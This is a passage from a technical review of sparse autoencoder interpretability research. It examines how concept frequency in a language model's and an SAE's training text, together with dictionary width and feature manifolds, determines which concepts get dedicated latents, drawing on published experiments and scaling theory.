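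Using only one-word concepts makes counting easier but limits how far the result generalises. A dictionary might cover "zirconium" with a latent tied to that word, but it couldn't do the same for a concept that people express in many ways, like deception. Even the London boroughs would be awkward to include, because Tower Hamlets is two words and most uses of "barking" don't refer to Barking and Dagenham.

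A concept that fails the test may also be covered by several latents together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how common this is for images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on vectors from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the latents with human labels for the images. One collection contains bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape or leg colour.

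For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues looked for the single latent whose firings best matched the label, by F1. Then they built small groups, adding one latent at a time to cover cases the group still missed, and counted the attribute as present if any latent in the group fired. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. In one test that allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes ended up with five or fewer. Even the groups did much worse than simple linear classifiers trained on the original vectors with the labels, so the vectors contained information about the attributes that no small group of latents isolated. A count of dedicated latents, like the one for Sonnet, would classify many of these attributes as missing.

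### Outside criticism

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic doubt about whether SAEs consistently find any particular set of features. The post compares 22 safety-related latents that Templeton and colleagues listed for the 1-million dictionary, such as latents for betrayal and for phishing attacks, with those listed for the 34-million one. Only 7 of the 22 had a counterpart. If dictionaries cover concepts in order of frequency, a concept with a latent in the small dictionary should usually have one in the large dictionary too, or at least several narrower ones.

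An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the published lists included only some of the dictionary's latents. A commenter estimated an 80% chance of finding counterparts for at least some of the 15 missing latents with access to the whole dictionary, and the author agreed that the lists might be incomplete.

A later test that used whole dictionaries found much more consistency. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, and latents that fired more often were more likely to have one. The earlier result of 7 out of 22 therefore probably understated the consistency, although the remaining 30% show that a larger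 dictionary is not simply a smaller one with rarer concepts added.

Commenters on the post also questioned the need for a billion latents. One had trained an SAE on chess data alone, got only chess latents, and concluded that anyone interested in a rare concept should train on text that contains a lot of it. The rule for Sonnet is compatible with this, because $p$ is a concept's frequency in a particular body of text, and the SAE's makers can choose different text. However, the measurement cannot separate the effect of the SAE's training text from the effect of the model's own training text.

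Others estimated how many features there are to find. One commenter guessed that Sonnet has about 8,200 dimensions and can store a number of features proportional to the square of that, which gives about 67 million. Another supposed that a 70-billion-parameter model memorises 6 billion bits of information, at 12 bits per feature, which gives 500 million. Both figures rest on guesses about a model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. But if either were right, a dictionary with a billion alive latents would have more latents than the model has features, and the threshold could not keep falling as $1/N$ down to once-in-a-billion concepts.

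### Checks on labelled concepts

Templeton and colleagues relied on explanations because they had no labels showing where each concept occurs. Later studies with labelled data can measure coverage more directly, but most use far smaller dictionaries and they often study data other than text.

Klotz and colleagues studied bird attributes including purple underparts, which very few of the photographs show. In a TopK dictionary with 256 latents, they took the group of up to three latents that best matched this attribute and looked at the four images that activated the group most strongly. None of the birds had purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

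That explanation is plausible and fits the result for Sonnet, but it concerns one attribute in one dictionary. The dictionary had only 256 latents for 312 attributes, so some attributes had to go without a latent of their own, whatever their frequency. Other attributes had different problems. For example, the latents matched to orange upperparts fired on birds that were orange underneath, so they responded to the colour but not its location. To show that rarity was responsible for the purple case, one would have to add photographs of purple-bellied birds and see whether a latent appeared, or plot coverage against frequency for all 312 attributes.

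Rarity can also mislead people who compare SAE designs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats coverage as a separate source of failure and warns that one architecture may appear better only because its training data contained more of the relevant concepts.

In these image studies, widening the dictionary helps only up to a point. A larger dictionary has more latents that might match a label by chance, and even an SAE with random weights scores better as it gets wider, so Klotz and colleagues corrected for this. (Chance matches are less of a problem in the procedure for Sonnet, since the rater saw five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size.) After the correction, the match with bird attributes was best at 256 latents for one type of SAE, 512 for another and 2,048 for TopK. On everyday scenes with labelled objects, the match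 improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also reports that coverage of labelled image concepts stops growing once the dictionary is large enough.

A latent can match a concept's labels well without tracking the concept itself. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the one matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, at least one of them without a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. For TopK dictionaries on the bird photographs, the score on this test peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, while the match with the labels was still improving. Wider dictionaries may therefore appear to gain some concepts when their latents actually track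 things that often occur with those concepts.

A dictionary can cover fewer concepts than the vectors it decomposes. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface, and counts how many of 159 labelled classes can be detected by at least one unit, meaning a coordinate of the original vectors or an SAE latent. A unit passes if it ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member at least 60% of the time, or below it at least 60% of the time. This is a low bar, since chance would give 50%. The original coordinates covered 151 classes, while the SAEs, each with 1,024 latents, covered between 111 and 146. The count excludes classes that were too rare to score, where a frequency threshold would show most clearly.

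The closest thing to a replication on text is another experiment by Peng and colleagues, which used labelled texts on cities, biological species and other subjects, with concepts arranged from general to specific. For each concept, they picked the best latent and firing threshold on one part of the data and computed F1 on the rest. Average F1 generally improved with dictionary width, and it was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both broad and narrow concepts. This supports the finding that larger dictionaries cover more concepts, using a stricter criterion than a rater's reading of explanations. However, the larger dictionaries also used more latents per text (128, compared with 32 for the smallest), so the improvement may not be due to width alone. Because the scores are averages over each level of generality, they can't be used to find the frequency at which a concept becomes more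 likely than not to have a latent.

No one appears to have published a replication of the threshold measurement on an open language model, so the evidence for the $1/N$ rule still comes only from three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

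## Does the model's training text decide, or the dictionary's?

Templeton and colleagues could not tell which text's frequencies determined the threshold, because their SAEs' training text was so similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's. Open models often have the same problem. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists public SAEs for Pythia, a family of open language models, and describes the SAEs as trained on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile, which is also Pythia's training text.

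If the model's training text determines which concepts the dictionary recovers, a missing concept is missing from the model itself, and no dictionary will find it. Adding suitable text to the SAE's training data may be enough to recover the concept if that data is the deciding factor instead.

### How many times each network meets a concept

A concept can have the same frequency in both texts but occur far more times in the longer one. If a concept occurs once per billion tokens, it will appear about 2,000 times in a model's 2 trillion training tokens, but has only a 39% chance of appearing at all in an SAE's 500 million.

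For one kind of knowledge, there is an estimate of how many encounters a model needs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" in three open models. For each of about two dozen relations, they fitted a linear map

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

from the subject's activation vector $\mathbf{s}$ at a middle layer to the final vector $\mathbf{o}$, from which the model predicts the object. They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's vector, so that the model would, for instance, answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". These edits worked more than 90% of the time on average for relations whose subjects and objects had occurred together often enough. The required average was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the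 smaller OLMo-1B.

The thresholds are counts, and they held at every stage of training that Merullo and colleagues examined. For OLMo-7B, 1,000 joint occurrences meant once in 41 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint and once in 2 billion at the last. So the frequency required to reach the threshold falls as the model trains on more text. A pair at the lower frequency would appear an average of 0.25 times in the training text of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, which suggests that many features exist in the model but are too rare for the SAE to learn.

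This evidence is indirect, since a linear map for a relation is not a direction for a single concept, and frequency was only correlated with the quality of the maps. OLMo-7B also named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The edits for this relation worked only 44% of the time. If single concepts behave similarly, a model might answer questions about a rare concept without having a direction for an SAE to find.

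### Changing only the dictionary's text

The most direct way to test the effect of the SAE's training text is to change that text while keeping the model fixed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an informal attempt with Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest dictionary had few latents specific to one hazardous subject, so the team added synthetic passages about it to the SAE's training text. The most useful latents then covered particular aspects of the subject, whereas the most relevant ones had previously covered dangerous or illegal items in general. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the note doesn't include the frequencies needed to place it on the threshold curve.

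*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, uses the "refusal direction" in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, as a target that researchers can compute without an SAE. This direction is the average activation vector at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. The report compares two SAEs for this model, one trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. Both datasets had the model's chat formatting, so the formatting could not explain the difference between the SAEs.

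It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to fire on mentions of harm in general, whereas the closest chat latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests. We would expect this difference from the threshold, because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions to an assistant.

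The report also trains an SAE for each combination of the two texts and two versions of the model, before and after chat training. An SAE trained on the earlier version with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat version with the Pile. The SAE's training text therefore mattered more here than the model's chat training. But this is one concept in one small model, with a single SAE for each combination, and the earlier version may already have represented much of what refusal requires.

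### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned this approach into a method for finding rare concepts. They start with a general dictionary and a small sample of text on a subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training the dictionary on what they find to produce what they call a specialised SAE. In one experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, and used the retrieved text to specialise a 16,384-latent dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B.

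They compared several ways of choosing the text:

- BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the sample, giving more weight to unusual words.
- Dense retrieval turns the passages and the sample into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the sample's.
- TracIn picks passages that would push the SAE's weights in the same direction as the sample does, as measured by the dot product of their loss gradients.

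Dense retrieval beat BM25, especially on physics text in a different format, and TracIn did slightly better still. Further training on all of OpenWebText did worst, so the benefit came from the choice of text and not just from more training. Repeatedly training on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on text in the other format, which suggests overfitting.

To test whether the dictionary covered rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most promotes in the model's output. They checked what share of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The share was considerably higher for the specialised dictionary, and the added tokens were often physics terms. A token's presence on a list is weaker evidence that the dictionary covers a concept than a dedicated latent would be, since the listed latent may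 promote nine other things.

Choosing the text does not remove the bias towards common concepts within the subject. To reduce it, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on token $i$, and $t$ sets the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Training weights each token's gradient in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. The high-loss token has 1% of the total weight with no tilt, 36% with $t = 1$, and nearly all of it with $t = 10$.

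In a tiny language model trained on children's stories, a large tilt lowered the reconstruction error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics dictionary, it raised the share of rare tokens covered and made automated explanations more predictive, but the latents also fired more broadly, which favours recall over precision. Because the tilt responds to high loss rather than rarity, it also gives extra weight to common tokens that are hard to reconstruct.

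Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised latents are more useful. They used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed latents that carried gender information, then measured the classifier's accuracy on whichever of four groups it handled worst: male professors, female professors, male nurses or female nurses. The general dictionaries were trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, and the specialised ones on another 8 million, retrieved using just five biographies.

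| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy, general | Worst-group accuracy, specialised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 latents, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 4,096 latents, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier almost erased the advantage for the full-sized dictionaries, but it remained large for the smaller ones, which kept only the first 4,096 latents of the general dictionary before any specialised training. A small dictionary can thus do much of what a large one does on a narrow subject. However, gender is not a rare concept, so these scores are better evidence about adapting a dictionary to biographies than about finding rare features.

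The retrieved text came from the Pile, the same dataset used to train Pythia-70M, the classifier's underlying model. This experiment therefore changed only the proportions of text that was already in the model's training data.

### Dictionaries trained on different texts

Peng and colleagues predict that two dictionaries trained on different texts will still overlap substantially. In their theory, a dictionary recovers the features most prevalent in its own training text, so two dictionaries should share the features that are prevalent in both texts.

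Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using five selections from the same 13 datasets: the full collection, only the datasets built from Wikipedia, only those not built from Wikipedia, and two made by dividing the datasets at random. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each selection and compared the dictionaries in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary matched a direction in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7. Features prevalent in both selections were more likely to match.

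For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%, so the texts were not similar enough to make every method return the same directions. This is a rather weak comparison, though, because a small change in the data can mix two components with nearly equal variance, changing the direction of both. Shared text may also partly explain the higher match rates, since the full collection overlaps with the other selections.

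*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their latents when only their random starting weights differed. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Peng and colleagues, since the models and dictionary sizes differ. Even so, much of the mismatch they found may be due to chance in training rather than to the text.

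The training text can affect how much an SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs with different starting weights on several kinds of text. For Pythia 2.8B, the two dictionaries shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the model itself had written, 22% on each of two collections of instructions, and 13% on a third. They shared 23% on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B. This suggests that an SAE finds less consistent structure in text unlike the model's own. But instructions are also narrower and more repetitive than general text, which might explain part of the difference.

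In five other models, dictionaries trained on the Pile agreed with each other at least slightly more than dictionaries trained on text the models had generated. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of web text. For rare concepts, broad coverage may be more useful than exactly matching what the model tends to write.

### The amount of text

Training an SAE on more text gives it more examples of every concept, even if the proportions stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by keeping 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activation vectors from a stream of 500 million tokens. They then compared each smaller run's latents with those of the full run. A latent had a counterpart if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the full run. The match was strict if both directions also had a cosine above 0.7 with that latent's directions. The results below are for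 Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, strict match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

A counterpart can be a poor match in meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the 5-million-token run fired on medical words, particularly about cancer, while its counterpart fired on mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict percentages may overstate the agreement. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began with the same random weights. Runs that began with different weights would probably agree less.

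By contrast, single latents identified labelled concepts about as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million. Concepts common enough to appear in a standard benchmark may need little data. The match rates are averages over all latents, so they do not show whether latents for rare concepts take longest to settle, though that seems likely.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activation vectors far from those already chosen. This improved automated explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. The selected vectors were up to 29% longer than average, so the method favoured long vectors, which need not represent rare concepts even when they are far from the others.

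### Exact counts in open corpora

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot count concepts in Sonnet's training text, but they can for Pythia and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, and for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count any phrase in one large corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses an index of an OLMo 2 model's entire training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

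Even an exact count of a phrase only approximates the count of a concept. Infini-gram searches for sequences of tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space changes the result. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses the index to count medical diagnoses, combines several spellings in each search. A search can join at most four alternatives with "or" and can find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other.

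Merullo and colleagues counted terms in OLMo's training batches, in the order the model was trained on them. Searching for about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors. Researchers can use such counts to find how often a concept had appeared in training by any given checkpoint. The SAE variant in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) could complement these counts, because it learns shared latents for several Pythia checkpoints and can show when a latent's feature emerges.

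No published study appears to have matched such counts to an SAE's latents. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) comes close by relating an SAE's reconstruction error to how often single tokens occur in OpenWebText. But a low error does not show that a token has its own latent, and OpenWebText resembles GPT-2's training text, so the original confound remains.

### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the effects of the two training texts, a researcher could compare four groups of concepts: those common in both texts, those rare in both, those common only in the model's, and those common only in the SAE's. Suppose an SAE for Pythia has 131,072 alive latents. If the rule for Sonnet carries over, the SAE should recover about half of the concepts that occur once in 131,000 tokens of its training text. "Common" in that text could then mean once in 13,000 tokens, and "rare" once in 1.3 million.

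A concept that occurs once in 1.3 million tokens of the Pile would have appeared about 220,000 times in Pythia's 286 billion tokens of training, so it is not rare in absolute terms. For concepts that are rare in the model's text, the researcher would want ones that appeared there perhaps a few dozen times, and would have to write new passages to make them common in the SAE's text. The table shows when each hypothesis predicts a dedicated latent.

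| In the model's text | In the SAE's text | If only the SAE's text matters | If only the model's text matters | If both matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | Common | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common | Rare | No | Yes | No |
| Rare | Common | Yes | No | No |
| Rare | Rare | No | No | No |

The experiments with chat text and specialised dictionaries count against the hypothesis that only the model's text matters, because coverage changed while the model stayed the same. They do not separate the other two hypotheses. If dictionaries recover real features, both texts should matter, because the SAE's text would determine which of those features come first. The SAE's text should be enough if dictionaries instead mirror their training text. These two hypotheses give different predictions for concepts that are rare in the model's text and common in the SAE's, which these experiments did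 not test.

Finding a latent for such a concept would not be enough to answer the question, because text can produce latents even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the resulting latents scored about as well as those for trained models, although the latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. The two-by-two experiment therefore needs a version with random weights, and its concepts should not depend on a single word. If a latent for an obscure frog also appears in the random model, it is probably responding to the frog's name.

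A trained model can also assemble a representation from context. If many passages describe the unfamiliar frog as small, blue and poisonous, the model can activate its existing features for those properties. If the combination is frequent enough in the SAE's training data, the SAE might give it a single latent, even though the model has no separate feature for the frog. One could test for this by checking whether the latent's direction is close to a sum of the directions for the properties, and whether the latent still fires when a passage names the frog without describing it.

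Researchers can easily randomise which concepts they add to the SAE's training text. They can list rare concepts, add a random half of them to the text, and repeat the training with several sets of starting weights. The effect of concept frequency in the language model's training text is harder to isolate, because concepts that are rare in the Pile also tend to be more technical and have longer names than common ones. The cleanest solution would be to train a small language model from scratch on text containing invented concepts, each randomly assigned to one of several chosen frequencies.

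## Why would a dictionary learn concepts in order of frequency?

Concept frequency affects what an SAE learns because training minimizes the average loss over many tokens, even though the loss has no term for frequency itself. A latent that improves the reconstruction on one token in 1,000 lowers that average 100 times as much as one that makes the same improvement on one token in 100,000. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses this observation to model how an SAE divides its latents among features. In the model, an SAE covers features in order of frequency, but there is also a case in which most latents go to a few common features.

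### Dividing up the latents

Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and that the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents. If $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss from the feature when it is present, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, every feature lies along a single direction and has strength 1 whenever it is present. A feature without a latent then adds a squared error of 1. With one latent, the SAE can reconstruct the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A second latent doesn't lower the loss further. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best allocation is one latent for each of the $N$ most frequent features. Any other allocation would improve if a latent moved to a feature with none, either from a rarer feature or from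 a feature with two.

If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent $s$ above 1, the loss that further latents could still remove is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; \int_N^\infty i^{-s}\,di \;=\; \frac{N^{-(s-1)}}{s-1}$$

Increasing the width a hundredfold cuts this remaining loss to 10% of its original value when $s = 1.5$, but only to 63% when $s = 1.1$.

The rarest feature with a latent has rank $N$, so its frequency is proportional to $N^{-s}$. This matches the $1/N$ threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet only if $s$ is close to 1. If $s$ were 1.5, the threshold would have fallen about 42-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest.

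The model rests on several assumptions:

- Each latent fires for only one feature. Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, violates this.
- Each latent's direction lies within the line, plane or larger space that its feature occupies, and the spaces of different features are perpendicular. Superposition rules this out.
- The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents. TopK has no such penalty, and a feature's latent may fail to fire on a token where many stronger ones do.
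- Training finds the best allocation. Real training runs use a limited amount of text and leave some latents dead, and an SAE with enough latents may still not recover the true features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath acknowledge that real features break the first two assumptions, and they accept them to keep the mathematics simple.

### The quanta hypothesis

The mathematics of the simple case comes from an explanation of why larger language models perform better. As a language model's number of parameters grows, its loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of that number, although some abilities appear suddenly. To reconcile the two, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list.

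The hypothesis has three parts. First, a model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which quanta it has learned. Second, well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first. Third, the frequencies at which quanta help with prediction follow a power law with $s > 1$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with $P$ parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to $P$. The loss from the quanta it lacks is then proportional to $P^{-(s-1)}$, by the same integral as before.

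Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with $s = 1.4$. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, and larger networks learned more of them, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined many sudden drops.

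The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies $s = 1.083$ for the quanta. To estimate $s$ separately, Michaud, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar loss gradients, assuming that these relied on the same skill. The group sizes gave an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the artificial data, the same method gave about 1.1 when the true value was 1.4, so it provides only weak evidence about the exponent. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. That is consistent with the hypothesis if most tokens depend on several quanta, but also with gradual learning.

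The same arithmetic applies to SAEs. In both theories, the total loss is a sum over separate items, weighted by their frequency, and limited capacity restricts which items can be included. The arithmetic arguably fits SAEs better, because an SAE's capacity comes in equal, indivisible units, whereas it is only an assumption that every quantum uses the same number of parameters.

Features are only analogous to quanta. A quantum is a computation that improves the model's predictions, while a feature contributes a direction to an activation vector. A computation may use several features and share them with many other computations, so features and quanta may have different frequency exponents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call it highly speculative to estimate the exponent for features from language models' scaling laws. Two published laws have exponents of 0.07 and 0.34, which would put $s$ between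 1.07 and 1.34.

Later work has questioned whether frequency alone determines the order even for quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent of one another, and that the quanta researchers extract from a model often don't correspond to recognizable skills. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a learning time for each quantum:

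$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is how often examples require the quantum, and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. In a test with 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, the network mostly learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In another test, some tasks could build on simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the harder ones were only 1.1 times as common, but it learned most of the harder tasks first when those were five times as common.

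Such dependencies probably matter less for an SAE. The language model has already computed the features in the activation vectors, so the SAE does not have to build one feature out of another. But some features may still be harder to separate from the rest of the vector, which would delay them in the same way as a high $\kappa_q$.

The learning-time formula suggests a second reason for a dictionary to learn concepts in order of frequency, even if it has latents to spare. A rare feature appears in fewer training examples, which makes its average gradient weaker and its latent slower to learn. How much slower depends on the optimizer. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a learning time proportional to $1/p$ makes sense only for plain stochastic gradient descent, and the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. Using the Adam optimizer, Michaud,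 Liu and colleagues found that learning time on their artificial tasks grew as $p^{-0.81}$, so a task 100 times rarer takes about 42 times as long.

If an SAE has to encounter a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of training text also limits which features it learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this reasoning to derive a scaling law in which parameters and unique text jointly limit the number of quanta, since repeating the same text does not add new rare skills. For dictionaries, width and text play the same roles. If larger dictionaries are trained on proportionally more text, a $1/N$ threshold could come from the amount of text rather than the number of latents.

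### Features that can use many latents

One latent is enough for a feature that is either present or absent, but some features have more structure. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in order around a ring. Such a curved or multi-dimensional set is called a feature manifold. The SAE can cover it with a few latents that fire on most of it, or tile it with many latents that each fire on a small patch.

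A circle in a plane shows why tiling lowers the loss. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reproduce every point on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the ideal firing strengths add up to 1.27 on an average point. With 8 evenly spaced latents the sum falls to 1.05, because points are closer on average to the nearest latent's direction, and with 24 it falls to 1.006. An L1 penalty grows with total firing strength, so extra latents lower it, but by less and less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss could keep improving until there were dozens of latents.

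Suppose now that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $L(n) = n^{-\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the tiling exponent. As in Scherlis and colleagues' capacity budget, the marginal benefit must be equal for every covered feature at the best allocation. The gain from one more latent is about $\tau p_i n_i^{-(1+\tau)}$. Setting this equal across features gives

$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{\,1/(1+\tau)} \;\propto\; i^{-s/(1+\tau)}$$

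The SAE covers features down to the rank $D$ at which this formula gives about one latent. How fast $D$ grows with $N$ depends on the exponent $s/(1+\tau)$.

If the exponent is below 1 ($\tau > s-1$), features far down the list contribute much of the sum of the $n_i$. Most of the latents added to a wider dictionary go to features beyond the most common few, and $D$ grows in proportion to $N$.

If the exponent is above 1, which means $\tau < s-1$, the sum is concentrated at the top of the list. The most common feature then gets a fixed share of all latents, so $n_1 \propto N$. Since $n_D = n_1 D^{-s/(1+\tau)}$ has to be about 1, it follows that

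$$D \;\propto\; N^{(1+\tau)/s}$$

With $s = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$, so a dictionary 100 times as wide covers $100^{0.7}$, or about 25, times as many features. The most common feature takes about a third of all latents, and the ten most common take about 70%.

| | $\tau > s-1$ | $\tau < s-1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features covered | $\propto N$ | $\propto N^{(1+\tau)/s}$ |
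| Loss | $\propto N^{-(s-1)}$ | $\propto N^{-\tau}$ |
| Frequency of the rarest covered feature | $\propto N^{-s}$ | $\propto N^{-(1+\tau)}$ |
| Example with $s = 1.5$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.05$ |
| Features covered, 100 times the width | 100 times as many | 25 times as many |
| Loss, 100 times the width | 10% of its old value | 79% of its old value |

In both cases, features still get their first latent in order of frequency, because they all have the same loss curve in the model. In the second case, though, not every new latent represents a new feature. Different loss curves could also change the order, since a rarer feature whose first latent reduces the loss a lot may come before a more common one whose first latent reduces it only a little.

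In the row for the rarest covered feature, $s$ drops out when tiling dominates, and a small $\tau$ gives a threshold close to $1/N$. The $1/N$ threshold for Sonnet is therefore compatible with features whose frequency exponent is near 1, but also with a steeper exponent and a dictionary that uses most of its latents for tiling. A smooth power law in the loss is compatible with both cases too. If $s$ is 1 or less, however, tiling can't dominate in this model, because any positive $\tau$ is larger than $s-1$. So whether tiling can dominate depends on the value of $s$ for real features, and the firing rates of latents are only indirect evidence about that value.

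A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated an allocation with $s = 1.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. When $\tau$ was much smaller than $s-1$, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Equating the gains gives about the same number. If nearly all $N$ latents go to the manifold, adding another there gains $\tau N^{-(1+\tau)}$ relative to $p_1$, while adding one for the next uncovered feature gains $D^{-1.5}$. With $\tau = 0.05$, these gains are equal when $D$ is about 2.9 million.

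The mathematics comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which applies it to networks that divide their capacity among separate clusters of data. Brill links data points at random and derives the cluster sizes from percolation theory, the mathematics of such random connections. When the links are just dense enough for a giant cluster to form, the sizes follow a power law with $s = 2$. A ReLU network's error on each cluster falls with an exponent of 1, exactly on the boundary between the two cases. These values describe networks learning a task, so we can't use them to determine which case applies to SAEs.

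### Do real dictionaries tile?

The value of $\tau$ depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. With 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of roughly 0.05 as the number of latents grew from 100 to 10,000. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss had not levelled off by 10,000 latents.

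The result changed when the points' distances from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as they would for a feature that can be present more or less strongly. The loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. An eight-dimensional feature would therefore use about 16 latents, however wide the dictionary was, and coverage would again grow in proportion to $N$. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way as ReLU ones.

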